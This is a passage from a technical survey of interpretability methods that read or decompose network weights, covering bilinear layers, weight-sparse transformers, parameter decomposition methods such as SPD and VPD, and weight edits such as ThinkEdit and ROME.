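In small networks that classify handwritten digits, the eigenvectors were easy to interpret. Each digit has its own output direction, and when drawn as images, its most important eigenvectors often showed a stroke typical of that digit. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large, and keeping a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The most important eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

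The weights also revealed faults in networks trained without added noise. These networks had eigenvectors that focused on pixels near the edge of the image, which were active in less than 1% of examples. Pearce and colleagues used this to design patterns of edge pixels that made the network mistake one digit for another, without running the network. They were predicting from the weights how the network would respond to unusual inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues say surrogates make difficult. However, the network had only one bilinear layer.

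A layer in the middle of a language model has no labelled output directions, so Pearce and colleagues took these directions from SAEs. With SAEs on both sides of a bilinear layer, the weights determine a fixed number for the interaction between any two input latents and an output latent. This number does not depend on which neurons are active, although the SAEs' reconstruction errors still enter the calculation.

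One example, which the paper describes as cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. An output latent that promotes words such as "good" after "not" depends on the product of two kinds of input latents, those for negation and those for negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone. The output latent's two largest eigenvalues in magnitude are 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair in the x₁x₂ example. A calculation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the output latent's activation.

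Many other latents seemed to depend on only a few eigenvectors. In three language models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most latents, counting only the inputs on which the latent was active. But this depended heavily on the SAE. Training SAEs on one layer for up to 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the standard measures of SAE quality barely changed, with reconstruction error falling only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights were the same throughout, so longer training may have found directions that the layer computes in a simpler way.

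The bilinear model performed slightly worse than one using SwiGLU, a widely used gated MLP. On the same amount of data, a bilinear model with about 30 million parameters had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, which reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less training. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually removing its nonlinearity during further training. This raised the loss by about 0.05 compared with further training alone. The converted network has different weights and a different nonlinearity from the original, so an explanation of one does not automatically apply to the other.

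*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on bilinear layers, credits the idea to Lee Sharkey, who also co-wrote the Pearce paper and Goodfire's. It criticizes transcoders for circumventing the MLP. Bilinear layers make the MLP readable, but only one layer at a time. Stacking two gives a fourth-degree function and stacking three gives an eighth-degree one, so a single matrix no longer describes the whole. Attention also still uses a softmax.

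### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers have tried to simplify the connections instead of the nonlinearity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

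With so few nonzero weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries, or channels, of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up connections that the network needs elsewhere. Sparsity also makes the channels special in a way they aren't in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the residual stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by the number of nonzero weights connecting its units. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance. The network did depend on these circuits, since removing one and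 leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 units and 9 connections. An early MLP has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit, so a researcher might be able to find the circuit by reading the weights alone.

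Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Taking the signal as 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, the average behaves like this:

| List | Open brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
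| Short and nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Long and nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.15 separates the two short lists but misclassifies the long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

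This circuit would be much harder to find from the weights alone, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Some units also have more than one meaning. On harder tasks, the sparse models still spread concepts over several units that also have other functions, though less than dense models do. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and chose those circuits because they looked simple.

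*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining its role in one task does not show how changing it would affect other tasks.

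The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. For a given model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but also makes the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the models interpretable. Bilinear layers need very little extra computing power by comparison, but they make a smaller part of the network readable.

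### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Because of this drawback, Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense model, with a bridge between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder f, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder g, which does the reverse.

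Training made the translated activations resemble the real ones. The researchers also ran hybrid networks that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalised any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's. A four-layer model has four attention and four MLP sublayers, so there are 256 ways to choose which model performs each step, but the researchers trained only on hybrids that switch models once.

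Gao and colleagues then tested whether a change in the sparse model would carry over to the dense model. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote, set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was in the right direction but weaker. They call these results preliminary.

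The bridges bring back a second model. If they worked perfectly, each step of the dense model would satisfy

M_dense(h) = g(M_sparse(f(h)))

Using a bridged sparse model to explain a dense one has the same structure as replacing MLP(x) with TC(x). Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge can be viewed as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels. The sparse model, like TC, has its own widths, weights and nonlinearities. One can therefore read its weights without knowing which of the dense model's weights do the same job, or whether any do. The quotation-mark test changed the dense model's activations, not its weights.

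The sparse model is still a better substitute than a CLT in some respects. It includes attention, which a CLT leaves unexplained, and the hybrids tie it to the dense model at every layer, so it is harder for the sparse model to skip steps. But Olah's absolute-value example showed that a surrogate can use the wrong method within a single layer. The sparse model could do the same, and checking that it matches the dense model's predictions on ordinary text might not reveal the error.

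Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by training a bridged model on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusal. The bridged model would have to match the dense model only on that text. A researcher could use it to study the dense model's deception on that text, but would have little reason to trust it on a kind of deception missing from the training text.

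## Decomposing the weights themselves

Researchers can read the weights of bilinear and weight-sparse models because they trained those models to be readable. Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary network after training. Without changing the weights, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices and estimates which of them the network needs on a given input.

### Parts that add up to the weights

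The layer with neurons A and B shows why such parts keep the network's functional form. Its input matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), is the sum of two simpler matrices:

W_in = [[1, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0, −1], [0, 1]]

The first part reads x₁ and adds it to the input of both neurons. The second reads x₂, subtracts it from neuron A's input and adds it to neuron B's. Each part is a rank-one matrix, with one direction that it reads and one that it writes. A researcher can remove the second part gradually by multiplying it by a number m, the mask, and lowering m from 1 to 0. On the input (2, 3), this gives:

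| Mask m | Rows of W_in | Neurons before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1), (1, 1) | (−1, 5) | (5, −5) |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.5), (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 3.5) | (4.5, −3.5) |
| 0 | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (6, −2) |

Each row describes a ReLU layer with two neurons. A researcher could save any of these matrices as the layer's weights and run the network as before. By contrast, removing a latent from a transcoder may not correspond to any change in the layer's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the parts to a different set of coordinates for the same parameters.

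This split is one of infinitely many. W_in is also the sum of a part that contains neuron A's input weights and another that contains neuron B's. Parameter decomposition searches for a split in which the network needs only a few parts for each input. On the input (2, 0), for example, the second part of the first split contributes zero, so its mask makes no difference and the first part is enough.

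Singular value decomposition also writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, but it produces no more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, and it doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses the matrix's output. Parameter decomposition allows more parts than dimensions, as superposition may require, and selects them by their effect on the network's final output.

### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

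The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Each of its parts was a full set of weights for the network, so a decomposition into 1,000 parts took as much memory as 1,000 networks. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, ran the network with only the k highest-ranked parts, and trained those parts to reproduce the original network's output. It also trained the parts to add up to the original weights and to have low rank.

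*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes further problems with APD. Researchers have to choose k in advance, but nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model uses on a typical input. APD also found the right parts only within a narrow range of settings, and gradients are often a poor estimate of the effect of removing a part.

Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), followed in June 2025. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size can be described with only 1,536 numbers, half for the input direction and half for the output direction. SPD learns to estimate how much each subcomponent can shrink without changing the output, instead of using a fixed k, and it tests these estimates by shrinking subcomponents at random. Bushnaq and colleagues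 report that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every small test network from the APD work and in two harder networks on which APD struggled.

Applying SPD to language models revealed problems that had not appeared in the small networks. The latest method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, responds to these problems. It keeps most of SPD but adds a penalty on subcomponents that the network needs often and a search for the most damaging way to shrink the subcomponents.

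Local loss landscape decomposition, a 2025 variant, also looks for directions in parameter space but doesn't test them by ablation. For each input, it measures the difference between the network's output and a reference output, and takes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. It then looks for a set of directions such that only a few are needed to reconstruct each gradient. The result describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights, whereas the three ablation-based methods test what happens when whole parts are removed.

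### Estimating which parts the network needs

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where v_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads and u_c the direction that it writes. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce, so the sum always equals W exactly.

Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. An importance of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent at that position would not change the network's output, and an importance of 1 means that removing any of it would. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

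Measuring these values directly would take too many runs of the network, so a second network learns to predict them. SPD used a tiny MLP for each subcomponent, whose only input was how strongly the current input activated that subcomponent. VPD uses a single transformer that receives the activations entering every weight matrix at all positions in the text, including later ones. Later positions matter because attention may use what a subcomponent wrote at position 3 to make a prediction at position 10.

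Judging by its published dimensions, this second network has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model in the VPD experiments. It is also a fitted function with a different form from the network under study, so parameter decomposition does not avoid such functions entirely. But it only selects the parts, and the original architecture still computes the output, using pieces of the original weights.

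The importance values set limits on the masks. The mask for a subcomponent with importance g is

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.3, the mask can be anything from 0.3 to 1, and if g is 0, it can take any value. Training runs the network with masked weights and penalises any difference between its predictions and the original ones. The measure of difference is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

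Masks can differ between positions, so a masked run may use different weights for each token. The weights at each position are valid for the architecture, but the run as a whole does not correspond to a single edited network. To get one, a researcher has to remove the same parts at every position.

### Random masks and worst-case masks

Random values of r already rule out some false explanations. Suppose one subcomponent raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so neither would appear necessary in a test that always removes them together. With random values r₁ and r₂, the score changes by 3(r₁ − r₂), which is almost never zero, so training has to give both subcomponents a high importance.

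However, random masks are unlikely to approach the worst case. With 20 supposedly unneeded subcomponents, for example, the output might break only if a particular ten have masks below 0.1 and the other ten have masks above 0.9. The chance of drawing such a combination is one in 10²⁰. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, a deliberate search could find masks that made the predictions worse than random masks did.

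VPD therefore also adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. This adversary can change each subcomponent only as much as its importance value allows, so it cannot change one with an importance of 1.

A completely free adversary would be too strict. In theoretical models of superposition, a network can contain more circuits than neurons, with only a few active at a time and the rest adding a little noise. If 10,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random, their total typically has a magnitude of about 1. An adversary that removes every negative contribution leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which total about 50. Almost every circuit would then look necessary, although the network barely uses the inactive ones.

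To reduce this effect, Bushnaq and colleagues limit how closely the adversary can adapt to individual inputs. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must use one value of r per subcomponent for a whole batch of texts. During training, they save computing power by keeping the adversary's values of r from one batch to the next and updating them three times per training step.

### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

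A decomposition could reproduce every training output and still reveal nothing about the network. Take the 2 × 2 matrix 5I from the earlier example, and 100 training inputs of length 1 spread evenly around a circle. For every training input x, create a part 5xxᵀ, and mark it as needed on x and unneeded on the other 99 inputs. On x, this part alone gives

5x(x · x) = 5x

which is the correct output. The hundred parts add up to 250I, so a further part of −245I makes the total equal 5I. Mark that part as unneeded on every input.

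This decomposition has no error on the training data, needs one part per input, and adds up to the original weights. But it is a lookup table, whereas the network does not treat the hundred inputs separately. The table also has no entry for a new input that falls between two of them.

The table passes a test that removes all the unneeded parts together, but fails one that can remove any combination of them. For example, removing only the −245I part leaves 250I, which makes the output fifty times too large. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the stricter requirement with a lookup table of this kind that has one invented part for every input to a whole network.

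Without that requirement, explanations of single inputs would not combine. If the network needs a set of parts S₁ on x₁ and a set S₂ on x₂, then a network with the parts from S₁ and S₂ combined should give approximately the right output on either input. The lookup table fails this test too, because switching on the parts for two neighbouring inputs makes the output for each nearly twice what it should be.

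A decomposition of 5I that does pass has two rank-one parts, one for each axis. Almost every input needs both, so they belong in a single component. VPD has a separate clustering step for such cases, which groups subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

### The five losses

The quantity that VPD minimises is a weighted sum of five losses:

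| Loss | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Changes in the output under worst-case masks |
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | 0.0002 | High importance values |
| Frequency minimality | 0.0001 | Subcomponents that are important often |
| Remainder size | 10 million | Squared entries of Δ |

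The loss coefficients do not rank the losses by importance, since the losses have very different scales. The reconstruction losses are meant to make the decomposition mechanistically faithful. Random masks cover typical cases and keep training from stalling early on, while adversarially chosen masks cover the worst cases. Both kinds of mask apply to a random selection of weight matrices at each step, so some forward passes during training leave much of the network intact.

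The reconstruction losses alone would allow a trivial solution in which every subcomponent always has an importance g of 1. The importance minimality loss prevents this by penalizing the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. In an SAE, an exponent of 2 on latent activations would reward splitting, because ten latents at 0.1 have a total penalty of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single latent at 1. Bushnaq and colleagues explain in the SPD paper that importance values do not reward splitting in this way. If a necessary subcomponent splits in two, both halves are necessary, so each has an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles.

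The frequency minimality loss addresses a different problem, in which one subcomponent does several unrelated jobs. Two mechanisms that write along the same direction u but read along v_A and v_B can merge without increasing the rank:

uv_Aᵀ + uv_Bᵀ = u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ

Merging mechanisms that are never needed together leaves the importance penalty unchanged. The frequency loss penalizes merging by multiplying a subcomponent's total importance in a batch, s, by log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent that is important at eight positions then has a penalty of 25.4, while two subcomponents, each important at four positions, have a combined penalty of 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm mainly by trial and are not confident it is the best choice. They saw signs of merged subcomponents in some decompositions, usually with one function when the reading was strongly positive and another when it was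 strongly negative.

The last loss keeps the remainder small. The remainder is not a rank-one matrix, so it could contain a complicated computation. In principle, the reconstruction losses already prevent this by treating the remainder as removable, but in practice these losses never reach zero.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

All the results for VPD come from its developers, Bushnaq and colleagues, who tested it on a four-layer language model they had trained themselves. They decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of its 67 million parameters, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

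They gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were live at the end of training, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. An average position in a text used 205 of them, or 2.1% of the live ones:

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Used per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Each subcomponent of an MLP matrix in this model has 3,840 numbers, and each subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,536. The 205 subcomponents therefore contain at most 787,000 numbers, less than 3% of the number of decomposed weights. All the live subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, which is comparable to the 28 million decomposed weights. By comparison, the CLT for GPT-2 small in the earlier example was 30 times the size of the MLPs it replaced.

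Each query matrix, which helps determine the positions attention draws information from, has 768 rows and columns but only 512 subcomponents. Their sum cannot have a rank above 512, so unless the trained matrix has an unusually low rank, some of it must stay in the remainder, Δ. In layer 1, only 15 of the query subcomponents were live, and VPD treats everything else in that matrix as irrelevant to the output.

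Whether that is right depends on how well the model works without the parts VPD classifies as unneeded. The loss in the next table measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
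| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss of 2.72 shows that the remainder has little effect, but it comes from a model that uses all the subcomponents at every position. With an explanation that uses 205 subcomponents per position, the loss is 2.94. The increase of 0.23 matters because the original model had reached that level after only 12% of its training. Much of what it learned afterwards is either missing from the explanation or depends on subcomponents that VPD classifies as unneeded.

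Random masks gave a lower loss than removing every unneeded subcomponent. Random masks leave about half of each unneeded subcomponent in place on average, so the unneeded subcomponents may still contribute something useful together. The difference could also come from training, which included random masks but not the removal of every unneeded subcomponent at once.

The adversarial tests were much less favourable:

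| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. The adversary has the same options in every row and differs only in how long it searches, so the true worst case is at least 40.2. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore destroys the model's predictions.

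Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect or want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit noise. They suggest that a decomposition needs to withstand only the removals researchers are likely to make in practice, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. But in these tests the adversary had to use the same choices for a batch of 128 texts, which makes it harder to attribute a divergence of 40 to noise alone. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that substantially more robustness is possible.

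### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with ordinary transcoders and CLTs, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the increase in loss. Because the units are not equivalent (a CLT latent writes to several layers, and VPD splits each MLP into two matrices), they measured sparsity by active units per module, active units per MLP output, and active parameters. VPD increased loss less at the same sparsity on all three measures.

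But the transcoders had learned to reproduce each layer's activations, while VPD had learned to preserve the final predictions, which is what the comparison measured. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The results then depended on whether each transcoder received the original network's activations (clean inputs) or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders:

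| Method | Loss increase with clean inputs | Loss increase with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Each kind of transcoder matched or beat VPD in the conditions it was trained for, but did far worse in the other kind's conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with errors from earlier layers learn to compensate for those errors instead of learning what each MLP does. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when inserted individually and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were inserted together.

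VPD's stability is some evidence of faithfulness, because a method that captured each MLP's computation should work under all these conditions. However, VPD's training includes random combinations of masked and intact matrices, which resemble both conditions in the table, whereas each transcoder was trained for only one. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the role of this training. They also regard VPD's higher loss in matched conditions as an expected consequence of faithfulness, but the experiment does not rule out the possibility that VPD simply fits less well.

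VPD also used more training data than the transcoders, about 13 billion tokens compared with 500 million. The comparison does not show whether more data would have helped the transcoders.

In one test of interpretability, a language model saw a set of texts, all but one of which activated a given unit, and had to pick out the exception. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as latents from transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those from transcoders trained on the final predictions. VPD's result depended on ignoring importance values below 0.1, a cutoff that hardly affected the model's loss. VPD can also decompose attention matrices in the same way as MLP matrices, and the resulting subcomponents often span several heads.

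### Feature splitting and repeatability

A larger transcoder dictionary often replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones, a problem known as feature splitting. At the extreme, the dictionary could contain one latent for every training input. If the lookup-table argument is right, VPD should be less prone to this, because narrow, overlapping subcomponents would interfere with one another whenever masks switch them on together.

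To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. (This is lower than 9,972 because here they counted only subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens.) Sparsity and loss also stayed about the same. But when they enlarged transcoder dictionaries from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, nearly all the added latents were used.

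They then looked for latents that had split. In the smaller ordinary transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one. In the smallest VPD decomposition, only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match in the largest. But the VPD result is weaker than it seems, because subcomponents of different VPD decompositions generally had low similarity, and a subcomponent with no match does not count as split even though the larger decomposition has failed to reproduce it.

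Runs that differed only in their random starting values showed the same problem. For each subcomponent in one run, the researchers found the most similar one in another, using cosine similarity:

| Method | Average similarity to the best match |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| CLTs, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
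| Ordinary transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| CLTs, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

Untrained VPD directions score about 0.13, so the runs agree to some extent. VPD is also slightly more repeatable than transcoders trained with the same kind of objective, but much less repeatable than transcoders trained in the usual way. It seems to find a similar number of parts across runs, though not always the same ones.

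Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. A network may have many equally faithful decompositions, just as the matrix 5I splits equally well along any pair of perpendicular axes. In that case, different runs could all be correct, but a researcher could not call the subcomponents from any one run the network's mechanisms, because they would be just one of many valid ways to divide up the network.

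### Whether weights split into parts that work alone

Requiring the parts to add up to the weights is a weak condition, but parameter decomposition also assumes weight linearity, which means that each part can carry out its own mechanism when the others are absent. Transcoders don't assume this, and in the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, the latents did not even add up to the matrix.

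Nonlinearities are the main reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose that one mechanism reads x₁, another reads x₂, and both use a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). On the input (2, −3), the first mechanism alone gives 2 and the second alone gives 0, but together they give 0 rather than the sum of 2, even though their weights add up. When many mechanisms share a neuron, removing one can change when the neuron switches on for all the others. The weights would have to be quite special for each mechanism to work alone.

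Weight linearity approximately holds in the theoretical models of superposition described above, because removing inactive circuits usually has little effect. This supports the assumption, but the models only show that such networks are possible, and a trained language model may work differently.

The early successes of parameter decomposition on small networks are also weak evidence on this question. In some of those networks, each neuron belongs to a single mechanism, so one can assign every weight to exactly one part. Decomposition is harder when neurons serve many mechanisms, as they seem to in language models.

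Mechanistic faithfulness, in the sense that every removal in the explanation corresponds to some change in the weights, is a weaker requirement than weight linearity. Suppose that a network has mechanisms A, B and C, with weights a, b and c, and a correction k that cancels interference between A and C. Its total weights are a + b + c + k. The correction is needed only when A and C are both present, so removing C means subtracting c + k, and removing A means subtracting a + k. Removing both means subtracting a + c + k, not the sum of the two separate changes, a + c + 2k. Every combination of mechanisms therefore has a correct set of weights, even though a researcher cannot subtract a fixed part for A or C independently of the other.

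VPD could represent this network by making the correction a fourth part. This works if there are few corrections, but 1,000 mechanisms have 499,500 possible pairs, and an explanation with a part for every pair would be of little use.

If weight linearity fails, VPD would still return a decomposition, but it should need more parts or have a higher error. On the input (2, −3), for example, removing the part that reads x₂ would change the output from 0 to 2, so that part must have high importance. In the worst case, every part would be necessary on every input, and the decomposition would be no simpler than the original weights.

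The result of 205 subcomponents per position is thus some evidence that the small model's weights split in a useful way, though the split is only approximate, given the loss of 2.94 and the adversary's success after 320 steps. The model also has only four layers. A more capable model might pack more mechanisms into each neuron, which could increase either the share of subcomponents it needs or the error from leaving out the rest.

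## Editing weights on the strength of an explanation

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the mismatch of functional form makes it hard to edit a network's parameters precisely. Whether it does depends on the edit, because some findings about activations translate exactly into changes to the weights, while others can't be translated at all.

### Removing a direction from a matrix

Suppose that a researcher has found a direction d in a network's activations, scaled to length 1, and wants a weight matrix W to stop writing along it. The edit is

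W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

For any input h, the output of the new matrix has no component along d, because dᵀW′h = dᵀWh − (dᵀd)dᵀWh = 0. Its components orthogonal to d stay the same. In the layer with neurons A and B, W_out has rows (2, 1) and (0, −1). Removing d = (1, 0) turns the first row into zeros, so the layer's output for (2, 3) changes from (5, −5) to (0, −5), and its output for (3, 1) changes from (8, −4) to (0, −4). The ReLU doesn't affect the removal because it acts before W_out. The removal also works the same way whether d came from an SAE or some other analysis of activations.

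After the edit, other parts of the network can still write along d, so clearing d from the residual stream requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream. Removing d may also affect other features that share that direction.

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) used an edit of this kind on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models were less accurate when the working was very short. They averaged the activations over workings of more than 1,000 tokens and over workings of fewer than 100, and took the difference as a direction for reasoning length. Moving activations towards the short end of this direction consistently lowered accuracy. They then suppressed the short-reasoning direction in the output weights of the attention heads that contributed most to short reasoning, about 2% of all heads, which changed 0.1% of the parameters. They report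 accuracy gains of 5.44% on answers with short reasoning and 2.43% overall. The edit did not require an explanation of how the heads determine reasoning length.

### A latent with its own threshold

A transcoder latent has its own threshold, so its contribution can be subtracted from the real layer only if the layer's neurons can switch on and off at the right inputs to match that threshold.

Suppose that a researcher fits a transcoder to neurons A and B using only the inputs (2, 3) and (3, 1), and gets these two latents:

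| Latent | Reads | Writes | Activation on (2, 3) | Activation on (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−1, 1) | (5, −5) | 1 | 0 |
| Q | (1, −1) | (4, −2) | 0 | 2 |

The transcoder reproduces both outputs exactly. Q is easy to remove from the layer because it reads the same direction as neuron A. Changing A's write direction from (2, 0) to (−2, 2) subtracts Q's contribution on every input.

No such edit exists for P. On the input (−3, 1), P has an activation of 4, so removing it should change the layer's output from (0, 0) to (−20, 20). But A and B are both inactive on this input, so changing their output weights has no effect. Changing their input weights as well does not help, because the required function bends along two lines and has no region where it is zero throughout, while two ReLU neurons that bend along two lines always leave a region where both are inactive.

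An edit can still appear to work on the original data. If A writes (4, −2) and B writes nothing, the output for (2, 3) becomes zero and the output for (3, 1) stays at (8, −4), as required. But the output for (5, −1) changes from (16, −4) to (24, −12), even though P is inactive there and the output should stay the same. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so it may allow a much closer approximation.

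One alternative is to replace the layer with the transcoder, since a latent is trivial to delete from a transcoder. The model then has all the transcoder's errors, and each transcoder is much larger than the layer it replaces.

Another option is to leave the weights alone and change activations while the model runs. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) lists three drawbacks of doing this with SAEs: the text becomes less coherent, the large dictionaries need a lot of computing power, and the change is not permanent. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the intervention. Intervening on a single ReLU latent can take little computing power, since only its own read direction matters, but designs that keep the k largest latents need the whole dictionary to determine which ones are active.

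A researcher could also widen the layer by adding a third neuron that reads (−1, 1) and writes (−5, 5). This neuron would cancel P on every input and be saved with the other weights. In GPT-2 small, it would add 1,536 weights and a threshold, and it would need a ReLU in a layer that otherwise uses GELU. But the original neurons would still produce the unwanted contribution, so it would reappear in the layer's output if the new neuron were deleted.

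### Editing facts

Researchers were making precise changes to weights before transcoders existed. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a single fact, such as the city where a model places the Eiffel Tower. ROME treats an MLP's output matrix W as a memory. The neuron activations k that a subject produces are the key, and the output Wk is the value. To make the key k produce a new value v, ROME sets

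W′ = W + (v − Wk)aᵀ, with a · k = 1

The output for any other key k′ changes by (v − Wk)(a · k′), so the vector a should overlap as little as possible with the keys of other inputs. ROME chooses this vector using statistics from ordinary text.

In the small layer, the input (3, 1) produces the key (2, 4). To change the output for this input to zero, a researcher could use a = (0.1, 0.2), which points along the key, but this also changes the output for (2, 3) from (5, −5) to (−3, −1). Using a = (0.5, 0) instead leaves the output for (2, 3) unchanged and gives the same edit that removed latent Q. ROME can therefore make a targeted edit using activations and the weight matrix, without an explanation of what the neurons represent.

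Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit with causal tracing, which corrupts the subject in a prompt and then restores activations one place at a time to see where this recovers the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing results were poor predictors of which layer to edit, and that edits could succeed in places other than where tracing located a fact. One reason may be that many layers write to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes.

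Many researchers had used successful edits to check their conclusions about where a network stores something. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or the best place to edit, or that editing works better where the localisation is stronger. The same caution applies to edits based on transcoders or parameter decomposition.

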